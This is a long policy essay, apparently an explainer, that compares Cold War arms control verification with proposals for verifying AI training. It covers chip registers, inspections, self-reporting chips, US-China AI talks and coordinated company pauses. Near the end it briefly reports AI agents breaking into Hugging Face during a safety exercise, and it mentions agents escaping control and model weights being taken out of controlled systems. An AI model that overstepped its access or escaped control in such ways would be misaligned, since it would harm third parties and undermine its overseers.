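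The Group showed that rivals can work on verification before they settle their political differences. Its members gave governments a shared account of what the instruments could detect without first agreeing on what each government wanted. But they could not supply the political will for the treaty. Diplomats began negotiating it only after the Cold War ended, and it has still not entered into force because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so.

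The Group also had an easier task than its AI equivalent would. Seismologists can detect an explosion from another country without entering the test site, but checking a training run may require data from inside the data centre. AI experts also could not take twenty years, because the chips and training methods would change many times. Daley proposes short rounds of testing that AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists could begin unofficially. Each round would measure what a monitoring tool detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.

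## What happened when parties cheated, worked around the limits or left?

The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the ABM Treaty, but satellites detected it early and it did little military harm. Other arms agreements failed in ways that were harder to detect or respond to.

### A ban without inspectors

In 1969 the United States renounced biological weapons, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The American and Soviet governments negotiated the final wording. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, they dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

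At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff, according to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*. At least seven of its factories were kept ready for wartime production, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order.

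Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made medicines and veterinary products. Smithson notes that weapons laboratories have few features a satellite could identify. The American Defense Intelligence Agency pointed out that research was ambiguous too, since a scientist might study how a germ spreads through the air either to protect people from it or to attack them with it.

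Historians still don't know whom the Soviet Union meant to use these weapons against. Slides from the University of Maryland (2019) suggest that the scientists who proposed the expansion mainly wanted money for molecular genetics, and that the end of the American programme gave the Soviet Union a chance to get ahead. If so, American restraint made a breach more attractive.

The United States may also have misled the Soviet Union about its own conduct. After renouncing biological weapons, it used a double agent until mid-1971 to send false messages that it was secretly still developing them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says this may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the messages did not affect the Soviet decision to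 break the treaty. He also found no mention of the messages in the Central Committee documents he saw, but those date only from 1986 to 1992.

### Suspicion without proof

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. According to Wampler and Blanton's *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (2001), American analysts went back to old satellite images after émigrés reported an accident at a military site, and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around it. The CIA soon called the evidence of a weapons accident circumstantial but compelling. The Soviet government blamed infected meat and refused to let investigators visit.

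The CIA had asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review the evidence, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that it supported the Soviet explanation. American officials had also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain", a charge that investigators eventually found unsubstantiated, and this probably made him more sceptical of their claims about the anthrax. Other scientists pointed out that even a leak of anthrax would not prove a breach, because the convention allowed research on defences against biological weapons.

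The Carter and Reagan administrations made six or seven formal protests about Sverdlovsk. Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the convention. The United States could not prove its case without access to the site, and the programme turned out to be larger than the Americans had alleged.

Better evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 when American and British leaders or officials pressed the Soviet government to end the programme. Gorbachev knew about it but repeatedly denied it existed. The American and British governments kept the matter private, partly because they did not want to weaken him while he was losing control of the Soviet Union.

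Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the breach in 1992, and Meselson could then visit Sverdlovsk. Autopsy samples and wind records convinced him that the anthrax had come from the military site. Russia also promised to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors, but the talks on access had collapsed by 1996, and the three main laboratories were still closed in 2014. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials went back to saying that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016).

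Inspectors might have caught the Soviet Union earlier, depending partly on how many of its sites worked on weapons. Suppose a country has 1,000 biological sites, 45 of which work on weapons, and inspectors visit 20 sites at random each year. They have about a 60% chance of visiting at least one weapons site each year. If they recognise a weapons site only one time in four, their chance of exposing the programme drops to about 20% a year, but reaches about 98% over eighteen years. With only three weapons sites, the eighteen-year chance would be about 24%.

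This calculation overstates the inspectors' chances, since a government that fooled them once could use the same trick again. But United Nations inspectors did uncover a biological weapons programme in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, despite Iraq's great efforts to hide it. Smithson takes this as evidence against the common view that biological inspections can't work. However, Iraq had just lost a war, and a great power would be unlikely to accept inspections on similar terms.

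In November 1986, when talks on banning chemical weapons seemed likely to lead to on-site inspections, the Soviet Politburo discussed a timetable for destroying its stocks of biological weapons. But it planned to keep the rest of the programme. The threat of inspections might therefore have led to a smaller programme that was easier to hide, instead of full compliance.

### After detection, what?

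Fred Iklé (1961), an American strategist, asked this question in the title of his article *After Detection – What?* In the compliance condition, q is the chance that a party both finds a breach and responds to it in time. Even certain detection won't deter a party that expects no response, or a response it doesn't mind.

The INF Treaty of 1987 is a good test because its inspections worked. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed all of these missiles. Inspections continued until May 2001, when they ended as the treaty provided. The ban remained in force, but inspectors no longer visited the places where either side might build new missiles.

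Gottemoeller writes in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* that after 2010 the United States learned that Russia was developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. As a senior State Department official, she raised it with her Russian counterparts more than 20 times between 2013 and 2016, but they would not acknowledge that the missile existed. The United States made its accusation public in July 2014. After Donald Trump became president, the Russians admitted to having the missile but said its range was too short to break the treaty.

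The treaty made this claim hard to disprove, as a former member of the American negotiating team explained on the website Just Security. The treaty defined a ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance it had flown in a test. This was a good measure because an army would not want to rely on such a missile at a much greater distance. But engineers can be confident in a cruise missile after testing it at only half its range, so the treaty defined its range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. A cruise missile that flew 450 kilometres in a test might be legal, or it might be able to fly 900. Outsiders would need design information to tell, and Russia was unwilling to share it. The negotiators had known when they wrote the rule that it could cause trouble.

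The treaty had also set up a Special Verification Commission where the two sides could work through such questions, but they hardly used it. Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, says they relied mainly on occasional meetings and public statements, and he counts this among the reasons the treaty collapsed. He doesn't claim that the commission would have saved it. Technicians might have settled the missile's range if Russia had wanted to, but the commission could not make Russia hand over the design.

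By the time the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019, it had persuaded its NATO allies that Russia was in breach. Gottemoeller thinks the United States was right to leave, because the treaty no longer served American security if Russia was ignoring it. But withdrawal also freed Russia to deploy the missile openly. A threat to leave deters cheating only if the cheater prefers the treaty to having none. Russia's denials suggest that it saw some value in keeping the United States bound, or at least in avoiding blame, but they don't show that it valued the treaty more than the missile.

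The United States could have stayed in the treaty and deployed more missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty did not cover. This might have reduced what Russia gained from its breach without ending the ban, but it would have cost money, and Russia would have benefited from a treaty that only the United States was keeping.

### More warheads on the same launchers

A party can also gain an advantage without breaking any rules. The Interim Agreement of 1972, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed together with the ABM Treaty, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Launchers were convenient to limit because satellites could count missile silos and watch shipyards building submarines. But the agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

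Both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. Suppose a country has 1,000 launchers, each holding a missile with one warhead. If it replaces 300 of those missiles with ones that carry ten warheads each, it still has 1,000 launchers but now has 3,700 warheads.

The Soviet Union and the United States both kept within the limits on launchers, but each deployed multiple warheads in a way that gave the other a new reason to worry. The Soviet Union put them on large land-based missiles such as the SS-18. American critics feared that these missiles had room for many more warheads than the United States could match, which would give the Soviet Union a chance of breakout. The United States put many of its warheads on submarines, which were hard to find because they were quieter than Soviet ones.

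Better satellites could not have prevented this, because neither side was cheating. Better ways of counting warheads might have allowed a more useful limit, but the Nixon administration wanted to go ahead with multiple warheads and would probably have rejected a limit on them even if inspectors could have checked it.

Gottemoeller believes that the build-up of warheads later gave both sides the main reason to negotiate actual reductions. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) used a rule that did not require inspectors to look inside missiles. It counted each type of missile as carrying the largest number of warheads with which it had ever been tested. An SS-18 counted as ten, even if the particular missile in a silo carried fewer. The next two treaties lowered the numbers further:

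| Treaty | In force from | Deployed long-range warheads on each side |
|---|---|---|
| START | 1994 | Down from 12,000 to 6,000 |
| Moscow Treaty | 2003 | Down to about 2,200 |
| New START | 2011 | Down to 1,550 |

### What New START's inspectors could count

New START, which the two countries signed in 2010, also limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Gottemoeller was its chief American negotiator. Inspectors could visit a missile and check whether the number of objects on its front end matched the number the other side had declared. They could also find out which objects were not nuclear, such as decoys meant to confuse missile defences. If an SS-18 carried six warheads, the Americans could now confirm that number instead of assuming ten.

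Besides allowing inspections, the two sides exchanged data, notified each other of changes and did not interfere with each other's satellites. Together these measures gave each government evidence that the other was reducing its deployed forces, whatever it thought of the other's intentions.

The treaty did not limit warheads in storage because neither country would let foreign inspectors into its storage sites, and negotiators again limited only what the other side could check. According to estimates in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), each country still had about 4,000 warheads when the treaty expired, most of them not deployed. If relations broke down, either country could put some of its stored warheads back on missiles.

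The Covid-19 pandemic halted the inspections in 2020, and the two sides did not restart them. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), he said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine. Russia also stopped exchanging data but promised to respect the treaty's limits.

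Both governments said they were still keeping to the limits, but it was harder for either to check the other's claim. They could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but without inspectors they could not tell how many warheads a particular missile carried. Trump later said the treaty was being "grossly violated".

### The treaty expires

In 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump did not take up the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time in more than half a century, no agreement limited the two largest nuclear arsenals.

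The United States objected to extending the treaty mainly because of China. Thomas DiNanno, the official responsible for arms control, said that a treaty with only one nuclear rival was no longer appropriate and that an extension would not have benefited the United States. A cap that keeps the United States level with Russia leaves it with fewer weapons than Russia and China combined, and China is building more. The treaty also did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons.

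But China had only a small fraction of the American or Russian arsenal. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, puts the Chinese total at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the other two. The 5,000 figure appears to include warheads that the 4,000 above leaves out. China is expected to have about 1,000 by 2030. The Chinese government says the United States and Russia should make large cuts before asking it to accept limits. Russia wants any wider agreement to include Britain and France.

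Another year of limits would have given the two countries more time to negotiate. Lynn Rusten, a former American arms control official, said the treaty had provided a foundation and that the United States had lost something by letting it go. But extending the limits without restoring inspections would have left the United States relying partly on Russia's word.

As the treaty was expiring, US and Russian negotiators meeting in the United Arab Emirates agreed that new talks should begin quickly, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). The two governments also restored high-level military contacts, which had been suspended since 2021. But in August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that no arms control dialogue was under way. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry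 Peskov, complained that talks should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. Like the preamble to the ABM Treaty, the declaration did not show what limits the leaders would accept.

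### Could better monitoring have saved these agreements?

The Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest case for better monitoring. The Soviet programme was so large that even mediocre inspections might have exposed it during the 1970s or 1980s. But the Soviet Union might not have signed a treaty with inspections, and the American government had helped to remove inspections from the draft. Proof would also not have been enough to stop the programme, which continued for more than two years after Pasechnik defected and the United States and Britain learned far more about it.

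The Soviet government did not act as a single player, which was part of the difficulty. Gorbachev knew that the programme was illegal, but military officials also lied to him about it. Yeltsin promised to shut it down and dismiss the people in charge, then left them in their jobs. A foreign government could reach an understanding with the leader and still face a breach by officials who had their own reasons to continue.

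Inspections after 2001 could have made it riskier to develop a missile banned by the INF Treaty, and a duty to share design data could have shortened the argument about the 9M729's range. The treaty might then have lasted longer if Russia had valued it enough to give up the missile when confronted. If Russia preferred the missile to the treaty, earlier detection would only have made the treaty end sooner.

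New START ended for political reasons. Its inspections worked until the pandemic halted them, and Russia refused to resume them because of the war in Ukraine. The United States let the limits lapse because it wanted a different treaty. More accurate instruments would not have changed either decision.

Sokov says that governments do not need to trust each other to negotiate, since distrust is the reason to want a verifiable treaty. He thinks they do need political will, which a shared interest in arms control does not guarantee. By his count, Washington and Moscow were negotiating for all but about five years between 1969 and 1991, but for only about five years between 1992 and 2025. During the Cold War both expected their rivalry to last for decades, so they tried to make it safer. He thinks Russia and the West now each believe that their conflict can be won soon, or that the other side believes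 this.

A side that expects to win soon has little reason to accept limits, so such expectations can turn a rivalry into deadlock. They can also change at different times on each side. In the winter of 2021–22, American and Russian working groups on arms control were making modest progress, but the United States refused to continue them after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2023 the United States was willing to talk again, but Russia refused.

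## What could the United States and China check about each other's AI development?

Arms control negotiators have often chosen limits that each side could check. In 1972 they limited missile launchers because each side could count the other's silos by satellite. The nearest equivalent in AI is a large training run, which needs so many chips for so long that it is hard to hide.

### What a training run leaves behind

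Suppose a developer wants to train a model using 10²⁶ operations, or single steps of arithmetic, on chips like Nvidia's H100. Each chip performs roughly 400 trillion operations a second and needs about 1.4 kilowatts of power, including cooling.

| Chips | Time to finish the run | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 14 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1.4 megawatts |

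A developer that wants the model next month has to buy 100,000 chips from one of the few companies that make them, put up a large building and find as much electricity as a small city uses. This leaves evidence, such as orders, shipments and new power lines.

Baker points out that nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because getting enough of the right material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Inspectors could focus on chips in the same way under an AI agreement, but chips are harder to track because they are common and look much alike, whereas uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation.

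Other sources of progress in AI leave much less evidence. If researchers find an algorithm that needs only a tenth of the compute, 10,000 chips can do in 29 days what used to take 100,000 chips the same time. People outside the laboratory might not notice, and developers could build the models that a limit of 10²⁶ operations was meant to prevent without exceeding the limit.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are even easier to hide. They fit on ordinary storage devices, and anyone who copies them gets the model without having to train it. Aarne and Petrie note that someone might need to tamper with only one device to take a powerful model out of a controlled system. Running a trained model or adapting it to a new purpose also takes far fewer chips than training it. An agreement could therefore limit the creation of new systems more reliably than the use of existing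 ones.

Even a perfect record of compute wouldn't show whether a model was dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) observe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently. AI has no comparable test for identifying a harmful system before it does harm. Some researchers are studying what happens inside models, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. So governments would have to limit compute as a rough stand-in for danger.

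### Counting chips

The simplest proposal is for each country to declare its chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, which would let inspectors compare the totals. If the factories have shipped a million chips and data centre operators declare 970,000, someone has to account for the other 30,000. They may have broken or be in a hidden data centre, where they could finish the training run above in about three months.

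A chip register can't prove that no unregistered chips exist. Early nuclear inspections had a similar limitation. According to Baker, the International Atomic Energy Agency at first concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system. Inspectors now also follow up tips from national intelligence agencies.

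An AI register that covered only American and Chinese territory would also miss chips that developers rent in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

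Declarations would reveal how much computing power each country has and where it is, including any its armed forces use. Baker thinks states could accept this, since almost all of them disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. A register of chips needs no new technology, and Aarne and Petrie expect that governments could build a basic version fairly quickly. Governments would have to agree on which chips to include, but Aarne and Petrie think the register could probably omit the graphics chips in home computers.

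### Going inside the data centres

Inspectors could test the declarations by visiting data centres and checking a random sample of the declared chips. If 1% of those chips are missing, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Baker roughly estimates that such inspections would cost about the same as or less than those states already accept under nuclear agreements.

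Inspectors could begin counting chips soon, but a count doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. The developer's own records might show this, but they would also reveal how its products work, and inspectors would have to make sure nobody had altered them. Inspectors have no accepted way to check how a rival uses its chips without learning its secrets.

### Chips that report on themselves

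Aarne and Petrie propose a second processor, sealed in the same tamper-resistant enclosure as the AI chip. It would produce statements about the chip's work that outsiders could check, such as that a training run stayed below a limit. This could prove more than a visit and expose less, but it is much further from being ready.

Many chips already have security features, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that these would withstand a determined government. Manufacturers mostly designed them to stop weaker attackers, and often in a hurry to get new chips to market. Each government would also worry that the other had planted flaws. Some people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and China might suspect the same of an American chip.

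The two countries could design the processor together and justify each choice to the other. If they couldn't work together that closely, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two produced different outputs. Each country could then rely on its own processor. Both would still have to trust the enclosure that protected the comparison, which might mean putting one country's enclosure inside the other's.

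The factories would also need watching. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking about one finished device in 1,000 for detailed examination. If the examination always reveals tampering, the chance of catching a bad batch depends on its size:

| Tampered devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

The test would almost certainly expose a plan to train a large model on tampered chips, but it would probably miss the single device that someone might need to steal a model. It also would not cover the AI chips already in use, which have no such processor. Countries would have to register those chips separately and monitor them until they wore out.

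### Looking from outside

Satellites can already photograph large data centres, along with their cooling equipment and power supplies. This needs no permission and exposes nothing that a rival couldn't see anyway. But the images can't show what is happening inside, and small sites may look like any other warehouse or factory.

The search methods reviewed in *How to Catch a GPU* might miss even a facility with 100,000 H100 chips, which could finish the training run above in a month.

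Remote sensing would be more useful alongside a register of data centres. If the United States had promised to declare all of its data centres, a photograph of an undeclared one would give China evidence of a breach, whereas today it would show only that the United States has another data centre.

### Baker's assessment three years on

In 2023, Baker wrote one of the first detailed comparisons between nuclear verification and AI. It covers agreements to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian forces, and test bans. He found that the strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failures, although only a few states had attempted serious violations. This finding concerns only detection. The INF Treaty collapsed even though the United States discovered Russia's banned cruise missile.

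Baker identified secrecy, cost and a lack of precedents as obstacles to verifying AI training. He thought governments could reduce all three to levels they had managed in nuclear arms control if they first developed affordable ways to check chips without exposing sensitive data and set up a limited inspection system that they could strengthen later.

Aarne and Petrie have made progress on the first by setting out how such chips could be designed, built and guarded. But their work is a plan for hardware, and they accept that the commercial versions probably aren't good enough. The United States and China have not begun the second.

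Some developments have made the task harder. New START, one of the strong systems in Baker's comparison, has expired. Developers now use more of their compute for training after the main run and for letting finished models reason longer, so a rule about the main run covers less of what makes a model capable. China is trying to build its own supply of AI chips. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that China had ordered few of the H200 chips that Nvidia is allowed to sell there, though he thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to watch Chinese factories as well as those that supply American companies.

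However, Baker expected states to resist costly verification partly because AI security was a low priority for them, and that has begun to change. By late 2026, the American and Chinese presidents were discussing AI at their summits.

### A verified pause

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal for a five-year pause by the United States and China, is a much more ambitious use of these tools. It relies on the two governments being able to declare about 99% of the relevant compute. The risk from the undeclared 1% depends on the total. If the two countries had the equivalent of 20 million H100 chips between them, 1% would be 200,000, enough to finish the training run above in about two weeks. A cheat would have to gather those chips unnoticed, and many would be scattered among small owners, but its rivals would have paused their own development.

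A pause would also make it more important to know what declared chips are doing. Companies would presumably keep the chips on to serve customers with existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish this work from training, and the tools for doing that are the least developed. Switching most of the chips off would be much easier to check, but very expensive. The plan would also have to allow for the time available to respond shrinking as the pause goes on. Governments could start with declarations and visits while engineers developed better chips, but the early checks would be weak.

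### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments are a long way from any such agreement. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed. No more official AI talks took place for over two years, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi then agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue.

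They went further when Xi visited the White House in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' announcements that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The wording was almost identical, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

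On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to use the channel to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to the American broadcaster VOA.

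His position on a deal with China alone was less clear. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) quotes him saying after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". At a press conference on 20 November, he said the two countries could set safeguards together, but also that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

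Also on 20 November, Bessent said on television that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The agreement he described is broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks.

It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November, or whether the incident channel is working yet. In early December the two armed forces were still talking about avoiding dangerous encounters. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports talks on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and on encounters at sea in Shanghai later that month. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida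 on 14 and 15 December.

### What the two governments have made public

The September announcements are the closest the two governments have come to common knowledge about AI. Each published its commitment to the dialogue and the incident channel, and each could read the other's text. If one later refused to talk, it couldn't claim to have misunderstood its promise.

The understanding on military AI is much weaker. It is common knowledge that Bessent described it, but not that Xi agreed to it in those terms. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The article also discusses what human involvement could mean. An officer might approve a whole operation or have to confirm each strike.

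The two governments also haven't explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Satellites could photograph a drone, but they couldn't show whether a person had approved its target. Even if both governments sincerely accepted the rule, they could still accuse each other of breaking it.

The public statements are also weak evidence of what each side would accept. Trump and Bessent have said that the United States must stay ahead. If they mean it, they value coming first much more than coming second, which makes a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock more likely. But they may also be addressing voters and investors, or trying to improve their negotiating position.

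Xi's call for coordination is ambiguous for a different reason. A government would make such a call if it feared losing control of AI, but also if it was behind and hoped to slow the leader down. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to a second VOA article. If so, China might not want a pause that preserved the American lead.

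### Talking without limits

An article in War on the Rocks (2026), an online magazine about security policy, argues that the September steps are *confidence-building measures* rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary and aim to prevent accidents and misunderstandings by making rivals less secretive and helping them communicate. The dialogue and the channel don't restrain either country's AI development, and they include no verification or enforcement.

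The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep the Soviet Union from misjudging American actions. In 2016 Barack Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The hotline worked without either side agreeing to limit its weapons, but neither side could use it to force the other to heed a warning.

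An AI channel could prevent a similar misjudgement. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If such agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, China might mistake it for an American attack. The United States could use the channel to explain quickly what had happened, though China would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

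Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Triolo also thinks a channel for sharing these reports will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information. That may be difficult, because a report on how an AI agent escaped control could also reveal its capabilities. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials have argued that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which gives Beijing a reason to share little if it expects this.

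The War on the Rocks article accepts that governments can easily abandon such measures. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement called the Vienna Document. But the article suggests that abandoning an established practice can itself be an early warning. If China and the United States had reported incidents to each other for several years and one suddenly stopped, the other would have reason to look more closely, even without any right to inspect.

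## What do AI companies let outsiders check, and what do rivals learn from it?

No government stands above the United States and China, so nobody can fine either of them for breaking an agreement. Companies in the same country are easier to bind. Suppose Alder and Birch have their original prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and their government imposes a penalty worth 2.5 on any company that races. The payoff for racing alone then falls from 5 to 2.5, and the payoff for racing together falls from 1 to −1.5. Pausing together still pays 3 and pausing alone still pays 0, so each company does better by pausing whatever the other does. Neither has to know what the other wants or is doing. If inspectors catch a racing company only half the time, the penalty has to be more than 4 for pausing to remain the better choice.

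The American government has made no such rule for AI, so companies still have to guess about one another. But they can learn from employees who switch companies, a source of information that governments mostly lack. An engineer who leaves Birch for Alder brings a good idea of what Birch's directors care about, even if a contract forbids sharing the details. Hiring can also send information to rivals. According to the newsletter thezvi, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over.

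Companies also face a legal obstacle that states don't. Antitrust law stops competitors from agreeing to limit competition, and a joint promise to pause might count as such an agreement. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett thought that even talking to a competitor about plans to pause could be illegal under European Union law. American courts might not accept public safety as a defence if they found a scheme anticompetitive. Alaga and Schuett suggested that each company could commit to pausing without consulting the others, or that an independent auditor could pass on warnings. They are not antitrust specialists, and they advised developers to get a legal opinion.

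### Could four people settle it?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), she points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge and imminent risk. She asks whether the four, if they talked and decided to pause together, would really fail to bring others along or work out how to police the pause. They would also need China's leader, but she asks what would stop the CEOs from contacting him.

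Grace is persuasive that four people can meet far more easily than two governments can negotiate a treaty. But she assumes that all four have already decided they want to pause, and each would have to find out whether the others have. Amodei has since written, in a second essay on slowing AI down, that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. thezvi notes that Amodei seems to mean a pause by Anthropic or by American companies alone, and wishes he would say whether he would want one that included everyone who matters. If he would, he may be in a stag hunt, but otherwise he is in deadlock, and talking to the others won't help until someone changes his mind.

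The four also answer to investors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that about 40% of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. Investors could punish a company that paused alone, but Alaga and Schuett think investors would have little choice but to accept a pause by all the leading developers. This supports Grace's case, because an obstacle to pausing alone may be much smaller for a group.

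### Stopping together when a model fails

Alaga and Schuett proposed a rule for developers. Testers would check the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model failed, its developer would stop training or releasing that model and any similar ones. The other developers would hear of the failure and do the same. They would resume only after someone had investigated the danger, added safeguards and confirmed that a safety threshold had been met.

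The rule could be backed by public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or a law. Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor was particularly promising. Each developer would let the same auditor test its models and warn the others if one failed. Birch would learn that Alder's model was dangerous, but not how it worked. If both companies trusted the auditor, this would ease the conflict between reassuring rivals and keeping secrets that stopped so many arms inspections.

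A company could abuse the scheme by triggering a pause dishonestly, either to hold its rivals back if it was ahead or to catch up if it was behind. The risk of honest mistakes would also add up across companies. If five developers each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one false alarm would stop all five. Under a contract, a company could also pay the fine and carry on.

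In 2023 Alaga and Schuett could name only one organisation able to do the auditor's job, a small group called ARC Evals. The group is now called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that has become the main outside assessor of both Anthropic and OpenAI. But the reported terms of its work don't require either company to stop when METR finds a danger at the other.

### The promises of 2026

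Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling more dangerous models, in September 2023. It promised to define each level of danger by the time its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argues that the company had not done this when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one did set thresholds for the next level.

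In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a more important promise, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Rivals had good reason to believe this, because the change made Anthropic look worse. They learned that Anthropic thought pausing alone in a close race had too many disadvantages. Pausing alone is a bad choice in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, so rivals still couldn't tell whether Anthropic would join a pause that others had started.

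In June, Anthropic publicly asked for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause in AI development. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to back an international system for slowing AI development. According to Axios, the signatories accepted that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Altman said OpenAI had helped word the petition and had paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

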